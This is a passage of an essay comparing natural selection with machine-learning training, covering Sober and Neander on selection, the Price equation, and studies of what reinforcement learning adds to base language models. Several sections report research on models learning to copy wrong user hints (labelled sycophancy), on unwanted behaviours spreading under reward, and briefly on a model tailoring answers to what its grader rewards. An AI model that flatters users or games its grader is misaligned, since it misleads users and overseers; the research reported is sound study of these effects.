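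Sober can accept all this and still defend part of the negative view, the part about individuals. On his account, selection may explain why humans have opposable thumbs, but not why Sam has one, which is due to Sam's genes and his growth in the womb. Neander replied that past selection affected which genes Sam's parents had to pass on. The dispute then depends largely on what would have happened if selection had gone differently. Sam might have been born without an opposable thumb, or he might never have been born and some other child would have lacked one. Sober needs the second answer, but population genetics can't supply it, because it describes how common traits are and not which individuals would have existed.

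Neander has the better case on how eyes or citrate-eating bacteria came to exist at all. Mutation produces each new variant, but without selection the combination of variants would almost certainly never have appeared. Nothing in the process has to represent that combination beforehand.

### When sorting becomes cumulative

Arthur's definition is meant to separate this process from mere sieving. A system undergoes cumulative selection if it meets three conditions:

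1. Its features vary randomly over time.
2. Some of its states persist longer than others.
3. The persistence of its current state is similar to that of its recent states, a condition Arthur calls memory.

Changes that make the system more durable last longer than those that make it less durable, which soon give way to other changes. An observer will therefore usually find the system in a durable state.

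Sober's toy fails the first condition because no ball changes and no new balls arrive. Arthur makes the same point with a similar device, a cylinder with finer and finer meshes, and with the weathering of granite. Water dissolves the feldspar and mica and leaves the quartz, which becomes beach sand. This sorts minerals on a large scale, but the quartz was already in the rock. A trait that makes no difference to survival or reproduction fails the second condition, even if it becomes common by chance. The lottery player who redraws every number fails the third, as does a population that mutates so fast that it loses good variants as quickly as they arise.

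The same is true of the college with ten places. A single round of admissions is only a sieve. If each year's successful applicants coach the next year's applicants, the process becomes cumulative and may eventually produce marks that nobody in the original hundred could have reached.

Arthur's conditions don't require a population. A single lottery ticket can meet them if someone keeps erasing the wrong numbers and writing in new ones. Some philosophers, including Sober, have treated selection as happening only in populations, and Arthur answers that a person can select a dish from a single menu. The comparison is unfortunate because a diner, unlike a lottery ticket, makes choices, but the arithmetic of the lottery doesn't depend on the comparison.

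### Things that last without reproducing

Selection without reproduction is harder to classify. In 2023 the astrobiologist Michael Wong and his colleagues proposed a principle, "selection for function", that covers minerals, stars and the chemical networks that preceded life as well as organisms. In all of these, many parts combine in many ways, and the combinations that last longest accumulate.

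Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, apply the idea to tumours, microbial films and other living systems whose overall arrangement has no offspring. They argue that selection in these systems differs from Darwinian selection in where the variants come from. A finch inherits its beak from its parents, but a microbial community may assemble anew from whatever cells are nearby. Such communities can still improve in a sense, because fragile ones keep disappearing while new ones keep forming. But without some continuity from one community to the next, each starts more or less from scratch, so improvements don't accumulate.

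In the terms used here, this is differential continuation, and often filtering too, but it becomes creative only if something carries over. Thomas and colleagues present their proposal as a way of describing patterns, not as a new cause of evolution, and acknowledge that other biologists have questioned whether it is useful for describing living things at all.

They also say it applies only where several arrangements coexist, which excludes the biosphere as a whole. Arthur's definition has no such restriction. He argues that if every mass extinction had wiped out all traces of what came before, the durability of the present living world would be a matter of luck. But if species survived in refuges and chemical cycles kept running, later living worlds could build on earlier ones, even though there was only one Earth.

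### Whether a passive filter can explain purposes

People say that hearts are *for* pumping blood, and many philosophers of biology think natural selection makes this literally true. On their *selected-effects* theory, a trait's function is the effect it was selected for, which is also the idea behind the teleological account of the frog's brain. The theory explains how a diseased heart can fail at its function, since it still descends from hearts that spread because they pumped. It also requires neither a designer nor the odd idea that a future benefit causes a present organ.

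García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, argue that natural selection is "a passive filter" and does no physical work. In their view, organisms do the work of staying alive and producing more young than can survive, and selection only blocks or permits traits that already function. Explaining a heart's function by earlier selection therefore never reaches the function's origin, because that selection depended on earlier hearts that already functioned. They propose to define functions by the work that organisms do now to resist the general tendency towards disorder. They also object to a description of brain development in which a mechanism "decides" which connections between neurons to keep, because the word suggests a person.

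They are right that selection isn't an additional force pushing traits along. Even in Luque's simulation, the balls do the copying. But an explanation of why something is there doesn't have to cite whatever put it there. In Sober's toy, gravity pulls the balls down, not the discs, but the size of the holes in the discs explains which balls reach the bottom.

The regress can also stop. The first tube that moved fluid around an animal's body did so because of a mutation, and it didn't need an earlier function to have that effect. Later tubes have the function of moving fluid because their ancestors' success at it is part of why they exist. Cumulative selection strengthens this reply, because past pumping helps explain why there were hearts in which later improvements could arise. Selection therefore did more than preserve a finished organ.

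The reply implies that the first useful tube had no function, however much good it did its owner, and García-Valdecasas and Deacon count that as a defect of the theory. They also point out that William Harvey discovered what the heart does two centuries before Darwin, without knowing about selection. A defender of the theory has to say that Harvey found the effect and that its history, which he didn't know, makes it the heart's function. Whichever side is right, a function in this sense is a standard that an organ can fail to meet, not a preference of the organ or of the process that produced it.

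### Reinforcement learning and the base model

De Vries's complaint has reappeared in machine learning. A *base model* is a language model that has been through pre-training but not yet through reinforcement learning. Developers often then use reinforcement learning to train it on problems that a program can grade, such as mathematics with known answers, and the model gets many more of them right. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds new solutions or only makes the model produce more often the solutions that the base model could already produce.

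A training procedure could in principle either only remove candidates or also create new forms. Arthur counts gradient descent as cumulative selection on a network's parameters, but he concedes that the variation is not purely random because the slope of the loss biases it. In reinforcement learning, too, every update changes the policy, and so which answers the model is likely to write next. But the grader can reward only an answer that the model has written.

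The arithmetic of a common algorithm, GRPO, makes the limit precise. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and the algorithm gives each of them an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one answer in eight is right and gets a reward of 1, its advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38, so the update makes the right answer more probable. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model learns nothing from the rewards for such a problem. Training on other problems may still help, because the same parameters produce all the answers.

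*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for the negative view and was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS. Yue and colleagues compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions, giving both many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@256 roughly measures how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

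Researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems it had not trained on. After 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the share it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent. The researchers saw similar patterns in programming, in problems with pictures, and in models with up to 32 billion parameters. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition, the AIME, the base model could solve 23, and the trained model could solve 19 of those 23 and no others.

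A model given hundreds of attempts may guess a right answer after faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning for 25 school problems that it solved less than 5 per cent of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. In a separate test on only two problems, they found that the trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to give.

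Their conclusion that training narrows a model's range doesn't hold in all of their own results. When they compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms on MATH500, an easier set of problems, all six trained models did slightly better than the base model at 256 attempts. The trained model also solved one problem in their programming list that the base model had not.

It is also hard to say what counts as "new". As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a program that picked words at random would eventually write every correct solution, so a solution counts as already present only if it turns up within a practical number of attempts. Arthur treats biological novelty the same way, calling an adaptation complex when a random search would take far too long to find it. By that standard, training that made a one-in-a-trillion solution common would have created something new, even though the base model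 could in theory have written it.

### What later experiments added

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether a sampling method that favours a base model's more probable answers could match the benefit of reinforcement learning without any training. This should be possible if reinforcement learning only makes the model's most likely answers more likely. On 120 AIME problems, training raised a small model's pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent, while the sampling method brought no consistent gain.

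They then let the base model write the answers but compared its top-ranked next token with the trained model's at every step. Where the two differed, at about 4 per cent of positions, they inserted the trained model's token. This raised pass@1 to 18.4 per cent, achieving about nine-tenths of the full gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, achieved about a third of the full gain. The inserted tokens also made the answers nearly twice as long, because the base model continued from text that included them. This resembles Neander's point on a small scale, since a few retained choices changed what was likely to come next. Given 256 attempts, the base model with inserted tokens solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4 per cent.

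An ordinary base model is trained on so much text that nobody can be sure which methods it has already learned. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, avoided this problem by using an artificial arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. In "evaluation" problems, which suit working forwards, the model gets a starting number and has to apply a series of steps. In "inversion" problems, which suit working backwards, it gets the result and has to find the starting number. The researchers showed a small model worked examples of one or both methods on problems of two to five steps, then used reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. The table gives the model's accuracy on the longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

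| Method in the worked examples | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model shown only forward working never learned to work backwards, however often it failed at inversion. The model shown both methods soon learned which to use for each kind of problem, so it was selecting between methods it already had. The model shown only backward working had no second method to switch to, yet it improved from 38.9 to 96.0 per cent on inversion by getting better at the method it had. This improvement occurred only when the training problems were harder than the worked examples. Practice on problems of two to five steps left both single-method models slightly worse on longer problems.

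Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge, and they found that the model could learn to chain several problems together only if some of its worked examples chained two. Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only seen separately, and the disagreement is unresolved.

Cai and colleagues tried supplying the missing variation from outside. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these, then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models and three sets of test problems, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed a problem, the trained models solved 226, but they failed 38 problems that the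 base models had solved.

The teacher supplied some of what was new in this apparently creative process. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions can go beyond its own base model. Results for ordinary reinforcement learning also varied widely around the average. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three sets of problems, in one case from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, and did better than the method with a teacher on two of them. It lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on all three. Whether training adds solutions seems to depend on the model and the problems as well as on the algorithm.

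All these experiments used models that are small by current standards, so they don't establish a limit on what larger models could learn with much longer training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite work in which prolonged reinforcement learning on hard problems did seem to produce new abilities, and they call the explanation an important open question. Reinforcement learning faces no general barrier to producing new abilities, since AlphaGo Zero learned Go that way from scratch. Yue and colleagues describe such systems as improving with no explicit upper limit, and they attribute the difference between these systems and language models partly to the number of possible moves. A program that plays Go at random against itself still wins some games, so there is always something to reward, but a language model that writes at random will almost never produce a correct proof, so it has to start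 from what pre-training has made likely.

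## The equation that natural selection and machine training share

In the first round of Luque's simulation, the blue balls tripled in number and the red balls doubled, so the blue share of the population rose from 50 to 60 per cent. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that covers every change of this kind. It splits the change in the average of any measurable trait into a part due to some variants multiplying more than others and a part due to descendants differing from their ancestors. No term in it stands for a goal or a wish. The equation also applies to a language model's answers, and researchers have begun to use it to track behaviours that nobody meant to train.

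### Deriving the equation

Suppose that each variant *i* makes up a share qᵢ of a population and has a trait value zᵢ. Multiplying each trait value by its share and adding up the results gives the population's average trait, which statisticians write as E(z). The derivation then takes four steps:

1. After one round, variant *i* has a new share, wᵢqᵢ. The factor wᵢ is its *relative fitness*. If there were 100 balls of each colour, there are now 300 blue and 200 red, so the whole population has grown by a factor of 2.5. Blue has a relative fitness of 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2, and red has one of 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. Because the new shares must add up to 1, the average of w is always exactly 1.
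2. The descendants of variant *i* may have a different trait value, zᵢ + Δzᵢ.
3. The new average is the sum of all the terms wᵢqᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ), which equals E(wz) + E(wΔz).
4. Subtracting the old average gives E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Since E(w) = 1, the first two terms are the same as E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the definition of the *covariance* of w and z.

The result is the Price equation:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

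Covariance is positive when variants with a high trait value tend to multiply more than average, and negative when they tend to multiply less. If the trait is being blue, with z = 1 for blue balls and 0 for red ones, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is the rise in the blue share from 0.5 to 0.6.

The second term matters when copies are imperfect. Suppose the blue balls are 10 mm across and the red ones 6 mm, so the average is 8 mm. If every copy is exact, the new average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 mm, and all of the 0.4 mm rise comes from the covariance. But if the descendants of blue balls average only 9 mm, the second term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−1) = −0.6 mm. The average then falls to 7.8 mm, even though the larger balls multiplied faster.

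### One form for evolution, inference and training

The covariance between relative fitness and size also equals the slope of fitness against size times the variance of size. In the example with exact copies, relative fitness rises by 0.4 over a difference of 4 mm, a slope of 0.1 per millimetre. Every ball is 2 mm from the average, so the variance of size is 2² = 4. The product is 0.4, the same change as before. The average size of a population therefore changes more when size has a larger effect on success and when its members differ more in size.

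Gradient descent has a similar form, since it moves a parameter by a step size times a slope. In the earlier example, with the parameter now written θ and a loss of (θ − 3)², the first step from θ = 0 was 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, put this likeness into a general formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here *f* is the slope, which Frank, an evolutionary biologist, calls the force. *M* is whatever multiplies the slope, *b* covers changes that don't come from the current slope, and *ξ* is random noise. Several familiar procedures differ mainly in what they use for *M*:

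| Process | What moves | What multiplies the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The average trait of a population | The variance of the trait in the population |
| Bayesian updating | The average over a set of hypotheses | The variance across the hypotheses |
| Gradient descent | One set of parameters | A step size that engineers choose |
| Newton's method | One set of parameters | The inverse of the curvature of the loss |

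Curvature measures how fast the slope changes. The slope of (θ − 3)² changes by 2 for each unit of θ, so Newton's method moves θ by 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and reaches the lowest point in one step. Adam, a common algorithm for training neural networks, scales the step for each parameter separately. It also adds momentum, which carries past movement forward and belongs in *b*.

Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, matches the equation exactly. Suppose one hypothesis gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6, another gives it 0.4, and a forecaster thinks the two equally likely to be right. If it rains, she divides each hypothesis's probability of rain by the average, 0.5, and gets 1.2 and 0.8. She then multiplies her probability for each hypothesis by its result, so the first rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A hypothesis's *likelihood*, the probability it gave to what happened,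 corresponds to the balls' rate of copying.

To get from a population to a single set of parameters, Frank first supposes that the variants become more and more alike, so that the slope of the line that best fits their fitness becomes the ordinary slope at a point. He then observes that the slope, the multiplier and the other terms are enough to calculate how far the average moves, even if no variant's share is known. The formula therefore also works if those terms come from somewhere other than a population.

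As variants become identical, their variance shrinks to zero and the population stops moving. To keep the formula usable, Frank replaces the variance with another multiplier, such as the engineers' step size. The replacement is legitimate, but it means that the two processes share a form and not a mechanism. A population can't move in a direction in which it has no variation, however steep the slope, whereas gradient descent can, because its multiplier doesn't depend on which variants exist.

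Frank also shows that selection takes the best step available, in the limited sense that it raises average performance more than any other change of the same size would. The size of a change is found by squaring the change in each type's share of the population, dividing by the old share and adding up the results. This optimisation doesn't require a planner, or anything else that represents the quantity being optimised. Physicists derive the paths of planets from a similar rule, the principle of least action, although planets don't compare possible paths.

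### Whether gradient descent has candidates

The online essay *Optimisation* lists gradient descent among selective processes. One reader objected in the comments that selection needs a varied population and some culling, while gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no real competition. Another reader replied that gradient descent can be seen as selecting among all the small steps it might take, which compete on how much each would lower the loss.

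The reply stretches the word "compete", because the algorithm calculates a slope and takes one step without trying any others. Some training methods do have a pool of candidates. An *evolution strategy* creates a cloud of slightly different parameter settings, measures how well each performs, and moves the centre of the cloud towards the best ones. Engineers use such methods when they can't calculate a slope. The objecting reader also cited work in which a language model trained this way behaved differently from one trained by gradient descent, so the shared formula doesn't guarantee the same results.

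The objection is right about a language model's parameters, but the model's possible outputs do form a population to which the Price equation can be applied. The model gives each possible answer a probability, and these add up to 1, as shares do. If an update raises one answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.12, that answer has a relative fitness of 1.2, and the other answers together lose 0.02. This is true in pre-training, where the candidates are possible next tokens, as well as in reinforcement learning. Even when the update is plain gradient descent on one set of parameters, the answers gain and lose shares as the balls did.

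### Whether the equation is only bookkeeping

The Price equation is true by definition. Someone who counts 300 blue balls and 200 red ones after the event can calculate that their relative fitnesses were 1.2 and 0.8, but putting those values into the equation only gives the 60 per cent blue that she has already counted. Frank acknowledges that the equation is a tautology when used this way.

He distinguishes it from two other uses. A biologist who has the shares before and after can try to infer what made some variants do better. If she knows in advance that blue balls triple and red ones double, she can calculate the new shares before they exist. The arithmetic is identical in all three uses, but the result can turn out wrong only in the last. So whether the equation is "only bookkeeping" depends on where the values of w came from.

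The equation can be useful even as bookkeeping. If the average size of fish in a lake is falling, its two terms distinguish between small fish leaving more young and all the young growing less. But since an identity can't fail, a perfect fit is no evidence for any account of the process, including the claim that it resembles natural selection in some further way.

Frank himself writes that natural selection "implicitly runs an inductive process" and infers hidden rules from the changes in a population. Darwin defended such verbs by saying he could expand them into longer descriptions, and this one is easy to expand without mentioning inference or losing any meaning. Traits that helped in the past are now more common, so the population's make-up carries a statistical trace of what helped in its surroundings.

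### Traits that rise without affecting the reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the equation to reinforcement learning. They treated each prompt-answer pair as a member of the population and gave it a trait score. For a trait that anyone can read off the text, such as whether an answer contains an apology, the second term is zero, because the same text always gets the same score. The average score can then change only because some answers become more probable and others less. They call the rise or fall of a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target *trait hitchhiking*.

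The researchers began with a case small enough to calculate completely, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, or 8,192 pairs. Each pair had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward. Each pair also had or lacked a trait. The researchers could make the trait more common among good answers, more common among bad ones, or unrelated to quality, and they could vary how common it was at the start. They then trained the table for 2,000 updates with GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same prompt.

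The trait became more common when it correlated with high quality and less common when it correlated with poor quality, although the reward never depended on it. As with the small green balls, there was selection of the trait but not for it. A trait that no answer had at the start could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

The curve from the Price equation matched the measured one. Soubki and colleagues point out that the two had to agree, apart from rounding, because they could list every pair. Nobody can list every answer of a real language model, so their result on sampling is more useful. When they estimated the covariance from at least 64 random pairs at each update, the total was off by no more than 0.0052 at the end of training. With fewer pairs, the error reached 0.024.

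### Following a hint

In their next experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters to answer arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6, by choosing from four options. Most training prompts included a suggestion from a user, such as "My guess is B." Depending on the run, the suggestion had a 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent chance of being right, and control runs had no suggestion. The model earned a reward of 1 for the correct option and 0 for anything else. They ran each of the six conditions three times, with 100 updates per run and the same questions in the same order across conditions.

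The effect of the hints was measured on 512 separate questions on which every hint was wrong. The measure is how often the model picked a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, minus how often it picked that option when the hint suggested a different wrong one. The result is 0 if hints make no difference and 1 if the model always copies them.

Models trained with hints that were accurate at least 50 per cent of the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the hints were 10 or 25 per cent accurate, or there were no hints, the effect was near zero at the end of training. In every condition, the sum of the sampled covariances over all 100 updates was within 0.033 of the measured change.

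With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Copying spread in the conditions where it clearly beat guessing, but not where it was equal to or worse than guessing. This pattern casts doubt on whether copying was a hitchhiker. Soubki and colleagues ask only whether the reward explicitly targets a trait, and the reward formula doesn't mention hints. Sober, however, defines selection for a trait by whether the trait causes success.

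The grader checks the model's letter against the correct one and ignores the hint, so a correct D earns the same reward whether the user suggested D or B. But a habit of copying earns rewards when hints are usually right, because it usually produces the correct letter. If someone swapped the right hints for wrong ones, a model that copied would lose its rewards, while a model that did the sum would keep them. The runs come close to that test, since they kept the questions fixed and varied how often the hints were right. Training therefore selected for copying in the runs with accurate hints.

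Training never rewarded the model for copying *wrong* hints. But a model that copies without doing the sum can't treat right and wrong hints differently, so by rewarding it for copying right hints, training also taught it to copy wrong ones. Fodor's frog likewise can't tell flies from pellets, so it snaps at pellets when it moves to a pond full of them.

Soubki and colleagues borrow an example from biology that raises the same doubt. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long. In 1982 the biologist Malte Andersson cut feathers from some males and glued them to others, and the males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. Because he changed only the tails, his result suggests that a long tail contributes to fitness, whereas Soubki and colleagues present it as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it. Their other example fits that description better.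 From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

The difference affects what an engineer should do. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. If the trait merely accompanies good answers, the model can drop it and do just as well. But the penalty conflicts with the reward if the trait is how the model gets answers right, and the model must then learn the arithmetic or do worse.

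Soubki and colleagues call the trait sycophancy, which means flattering someone to win favour. Their measure shows that the hint affects the answer, but not that the model is trying to please anyone. A model that copied a letter printed in the corner of the page would get the same result.

### Traits inside the model

Traits inside a model are harder to follow because the second term of the equation comes back. Researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to measure how active a feature is while the model processes a given text. But training may change how the model represents things, so the same text could produce a different score after an update, just as the descendants of a 10 mm ball might measure 9 mm.

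Soubki and colleagues removed this complication by freezing the lower layers of a two-billion-parameter model, measuring features at the top of the frozen part, and training only the layers above it. Any change in a feature's average activity then had to come from a change in what the model wrote. They followed 15 features while the model trained on school mathematics problems for 20 updates. Before training, five of the features tended to be active in correct answers, five in wrong answers, and five in neither.

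The first group generally rose, the second generally fell, and the third stayed roughly the same. Most of the change happened within three to five updates, although the model kept getting more answers right after that. The estimated changes correlated with the measured ones at 0.98. So a feature's link to reward at the start predicted the direction of its change, but not how large the change would be or how long it would last. The experiment also froze half the network, so developers who train a whole model would have to check whether each feature still means the same thing.

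### Forecasts with the replicator equation

All of these estimates required the model as it was after each update, because w compares new probabilities with old ones. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe their method as accounting rather than forecasting. Forecasting would require working out w before the update.

For a trait that is either present or absent, Price's first term reduces to a *replicator equation*:

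change in share = share × (relative fitness − 1)

This gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the blue balls. The calculation becomes a forecast if someone can measure a trait's advantage beforehand and assume that the advantage will last.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to do this at full scale. Beam is the AI company's first open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Reflection's engineers started from a model that had learned from example answers but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They wanted to know which of its behaviours reinforcement learning would make more common.

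Suppose a behaviour such as needless formatting occurs in a share π of the answers. Suppose also that answers with it score *g* standard deviations higher than the other answers to the same prompt. GRPO's advantages average zero within a group, so answers with the behaviour have an average advantage of (1 − π)g, and the others have one of −πg. According to Reflection, each batch adds weight to a behaviour in proportion to its average advantage and to how often it occurs. If *c* stands for the constant of proportion, the behaviour gains cπ(1 − π)g and its alternatives lose the same amount. The gap between them grows by twice that:

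change in log-odds per batch ≈ 2c × g × π(1 − π)

*Log-odds* are the logarithm of π ÷ (1 − π), and they rise whenever the share does. The behaviour will spread if *g* is positive, become less common if *g* is negative, and stay about as common if *g* is near zero.

The factor π(1 − π) makes the rate of change in Reflection's formula depend on how common a behaviour is. In Luque's example, by contrast, the odds of blue balls against red grow by half in every generation, from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25, however rare or common blue is. A rare behaviour in Reflection's formula changes slowly because training can strengthen it only when it appears in an answer. With the same advantage, the log-odds of a behaviour in 1 per cent of answers grow about 25 times more slowly than those of a behaviour in half of them.

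If the trait in the Price equation is relative fitness, w, the covariance becomes the variance of w, which is 0.04 for the balls. Their average growth factor therefore rises by 4 per cent, from 2.5 to 2.6, as the faster-growing colour's share increases. The average reward follows a related rule in Reflection's version, but it rises in proportion to the standard deviation instead of the variance, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Improvement stops when all the answers to a prompt score the same.

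The engineers measured π and *g* before training, from a few dozen groups of scored answers. They fitted the constant *c* on one completed run and reused it for the others. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains for each part of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, explaining about 62 per cent of the variation. The best simple alternative in the report was the pass@k ceiling, which reflects the problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts. It correlated at 0.46, explaining about 21 per cent.

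Reflection also used the formula to predict whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The engineers then added filters and changed rewards to suppress answers built on rigid templates and unnecessary formatting. The predictions for later runs are a better response than any perfect fit to the objection that the formula is mere bookkeeping, because they could have been wrong. However, they left more than a third of the variation in gains unexplained.

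A forecast from starting conditions also becomes less accurate over time, because *g* can change as the model does. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the grader is a model trained on people's judgements. Its forecasts used covariances, calculated before training, between traits of the starting model's answers and the planned change in reward. They ranked six versions of the experiment by their effect on a reference score, and the ranking was nearly right between steps 20 and 30, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In the runs where the model had changed most, the response matched the forecast early on but was two to three times the forecast by step 200.

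Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. A covariance alone can't identify those pressures, as the hints showed.

### Shoppers, passengers and foxes

The equation accounts for every change in these calculations without a term for preference, but that doesn't show that the process has no preferences. The same equation can describe sales to shoppers, who do have them. Suppose a shop sells 100 jars each of two jams in one month, and 300 of the first and 200 of the second in the next. The jams have relative fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8, which account for the whole change in their shares, even though people bought the first jam because they liked it.

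*Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (Frank, 2017) uses people's choice of transport as an example. Suppose that 50 of 100 people travel by train and 50 by car, and that a year later 60 travel by train. A planner might count each new train passenger as the recruit of an existing one who recommended the train. Train travel then has a relative fitness of 1.2, and the covariance accounts for the entire rise of 0.1. She could also count each person as the successor of their own earlier self. Everyone then has a relative fitness of 1, the covariance is zero, and the rise appears in the second term, because a fifth of the drivers switched to the train. The same ten people switched in both cases, so whether the equation records the change as selection depends on how the planner counts them.

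Belyaev deliberately bred his foxes for tameness. A fox's relative fitness depended on how tame he judged it, and the spread of floppy ears appears in the equation as a covariance between floppy ears and number of cubs. A run of winters that happened to kill the same foxes would have produced the same numbers. Long tails succeed in widowbirds because of the females, which biologists commonly describe as preferring them, and w combines that preference with every other cause of breeding success.

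It would be just as wrong to conclude that evolution has beliefs because it shares its arithmetic with a forecaster who revises hers. Luque's balls share that arithmetic too, and nobody thinks they believe anything. The equation uses only shares and trait values, before and after, so preferences can help cause those numbers without appearing in them. In Reflection's runs, the engineers' preferences helped cause them through the reward functions the engineers rewrote. The equation would also hold for a model that had worked out what its grader rewards and written its answers accordingly.

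## What a preference and an intention require

The Price equation applies equally well to shoppers choosing a jam they like and to balls that copy themselves, so it can't show whether a process has preferences. The answer depends on what a preference is. Economists often treat it as a consistent pattern of choices, whatever produces the pattern, and by that definition a sieve has preferences. Many philosophers and neuroscientists treat it as a state inside a system that helps to produce its choices, which a sieve lacks.

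### Consistent choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to describe how consumers behave without assuming anything about what goes on in their heads. His approach became the theory of *revealed preference*. If a shopper takes tea when coffee is available, her choice reveals a preference for tea, and the theory requires only that her choices be consistent. Under its main condition, the *weak axiom*, someone who has picked tea when coffee was available never picks coffee when tea is available. Under another condition, *transitivity*, a shopper who picks tea over coffee and coffee over cocoa also picks tea over cocoa. When choices meet such conditions, an economist can give each option a number, its *utility*, and describe the shopper as always taking the option with the highest number.

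Sober's toy sieve also meets these conditions for consistent choice, if we count the ball that settles lowest as the one it picks. Given a large red ball, a medium yellow one and a small green one, it picks the green. It also picks the green when only one of the others is present, and it picks the yellow over the red. These choices never conflict or run in a circle, because the discs sort the balls by size and sizes have a fixed order. An economist could even write a utility function for the toy, such as the negative of the ball's diameter.

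If consistency were the test of having preferences, the toy sieve would pass more easily than most people. Someone may choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, yet choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) cites this kind of reversal as one of many known departures from consistent choice, and adds that a poor extra option can make the choice between two better ones less clear.

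An economist can fairly reply that the theory was never about minds. Samuelson wanted it free of "any vestigial traces of the utility concept", and Spurrett notes that economists who kept using the word "utility" generally took it to imply nothing about psychology. That is harmless for predicting sales. But in this sense, saying that natural selection or a ranking program "has preferences" means only that it sorts consistently, which nobody disputes. The economist could also restrict the theory to agents, but would then need another way to tell which things are agents.

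### Shoppers who choose at random

Constraints can produce orderly demand even when individuals choose at random. In a 1962 paper, the economist Gary Becker imagined shoppers who pick at random among the combinations of two goods that use up a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is 100 and a unit of bread costs 1. Each shopper is equally likely to buy any amount of bread from 0 to 100 units, and spends the rest on milk. On average, they buy 50 units of bread. If the price rises to 2, nobody can afford more than 50 units, and the average falls to 25.

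Economists usually explain such a fall by saying that people try to get the most from their money. Becker's shoppers try to do nothing of the kind. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker’s Irrational Consumer*, reduces the result to one line:

average units bought = average share of budget spent on the good × budget ÷ price

When all combinations are equally likely, the average share is one half. Peck points out that any other average share gives the same pattern. If shoppers lean towards milk and spend only 30 per cent of their money on bread, they buy 30 units at a price of 1 and 15 at a price of 2. He also shows that the averages match the purchases of someone with perfectly orderly preferences who always spends the same fraction of her budget on each good, so the averages satisfy the weak axiom.

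A single random shopper often breaks the axiom. Suppose bread and milk both cost 1, and he buys 20 units of bread and 80 of milk. Later bread costs 2 and milk costs 0.50, and he buys 40 of each. He has broken the axiom because on both occasions he could have afforded the other basket. The crowd's average basket is 50 units of each on the first occasion, and 25 of bread and 100 of milk on the second. Neither average basket is affordable at the other's prices, so the averages are consistent. An economist who saw only the total sales couldn't tell that the individual shoppers were inconsistent.

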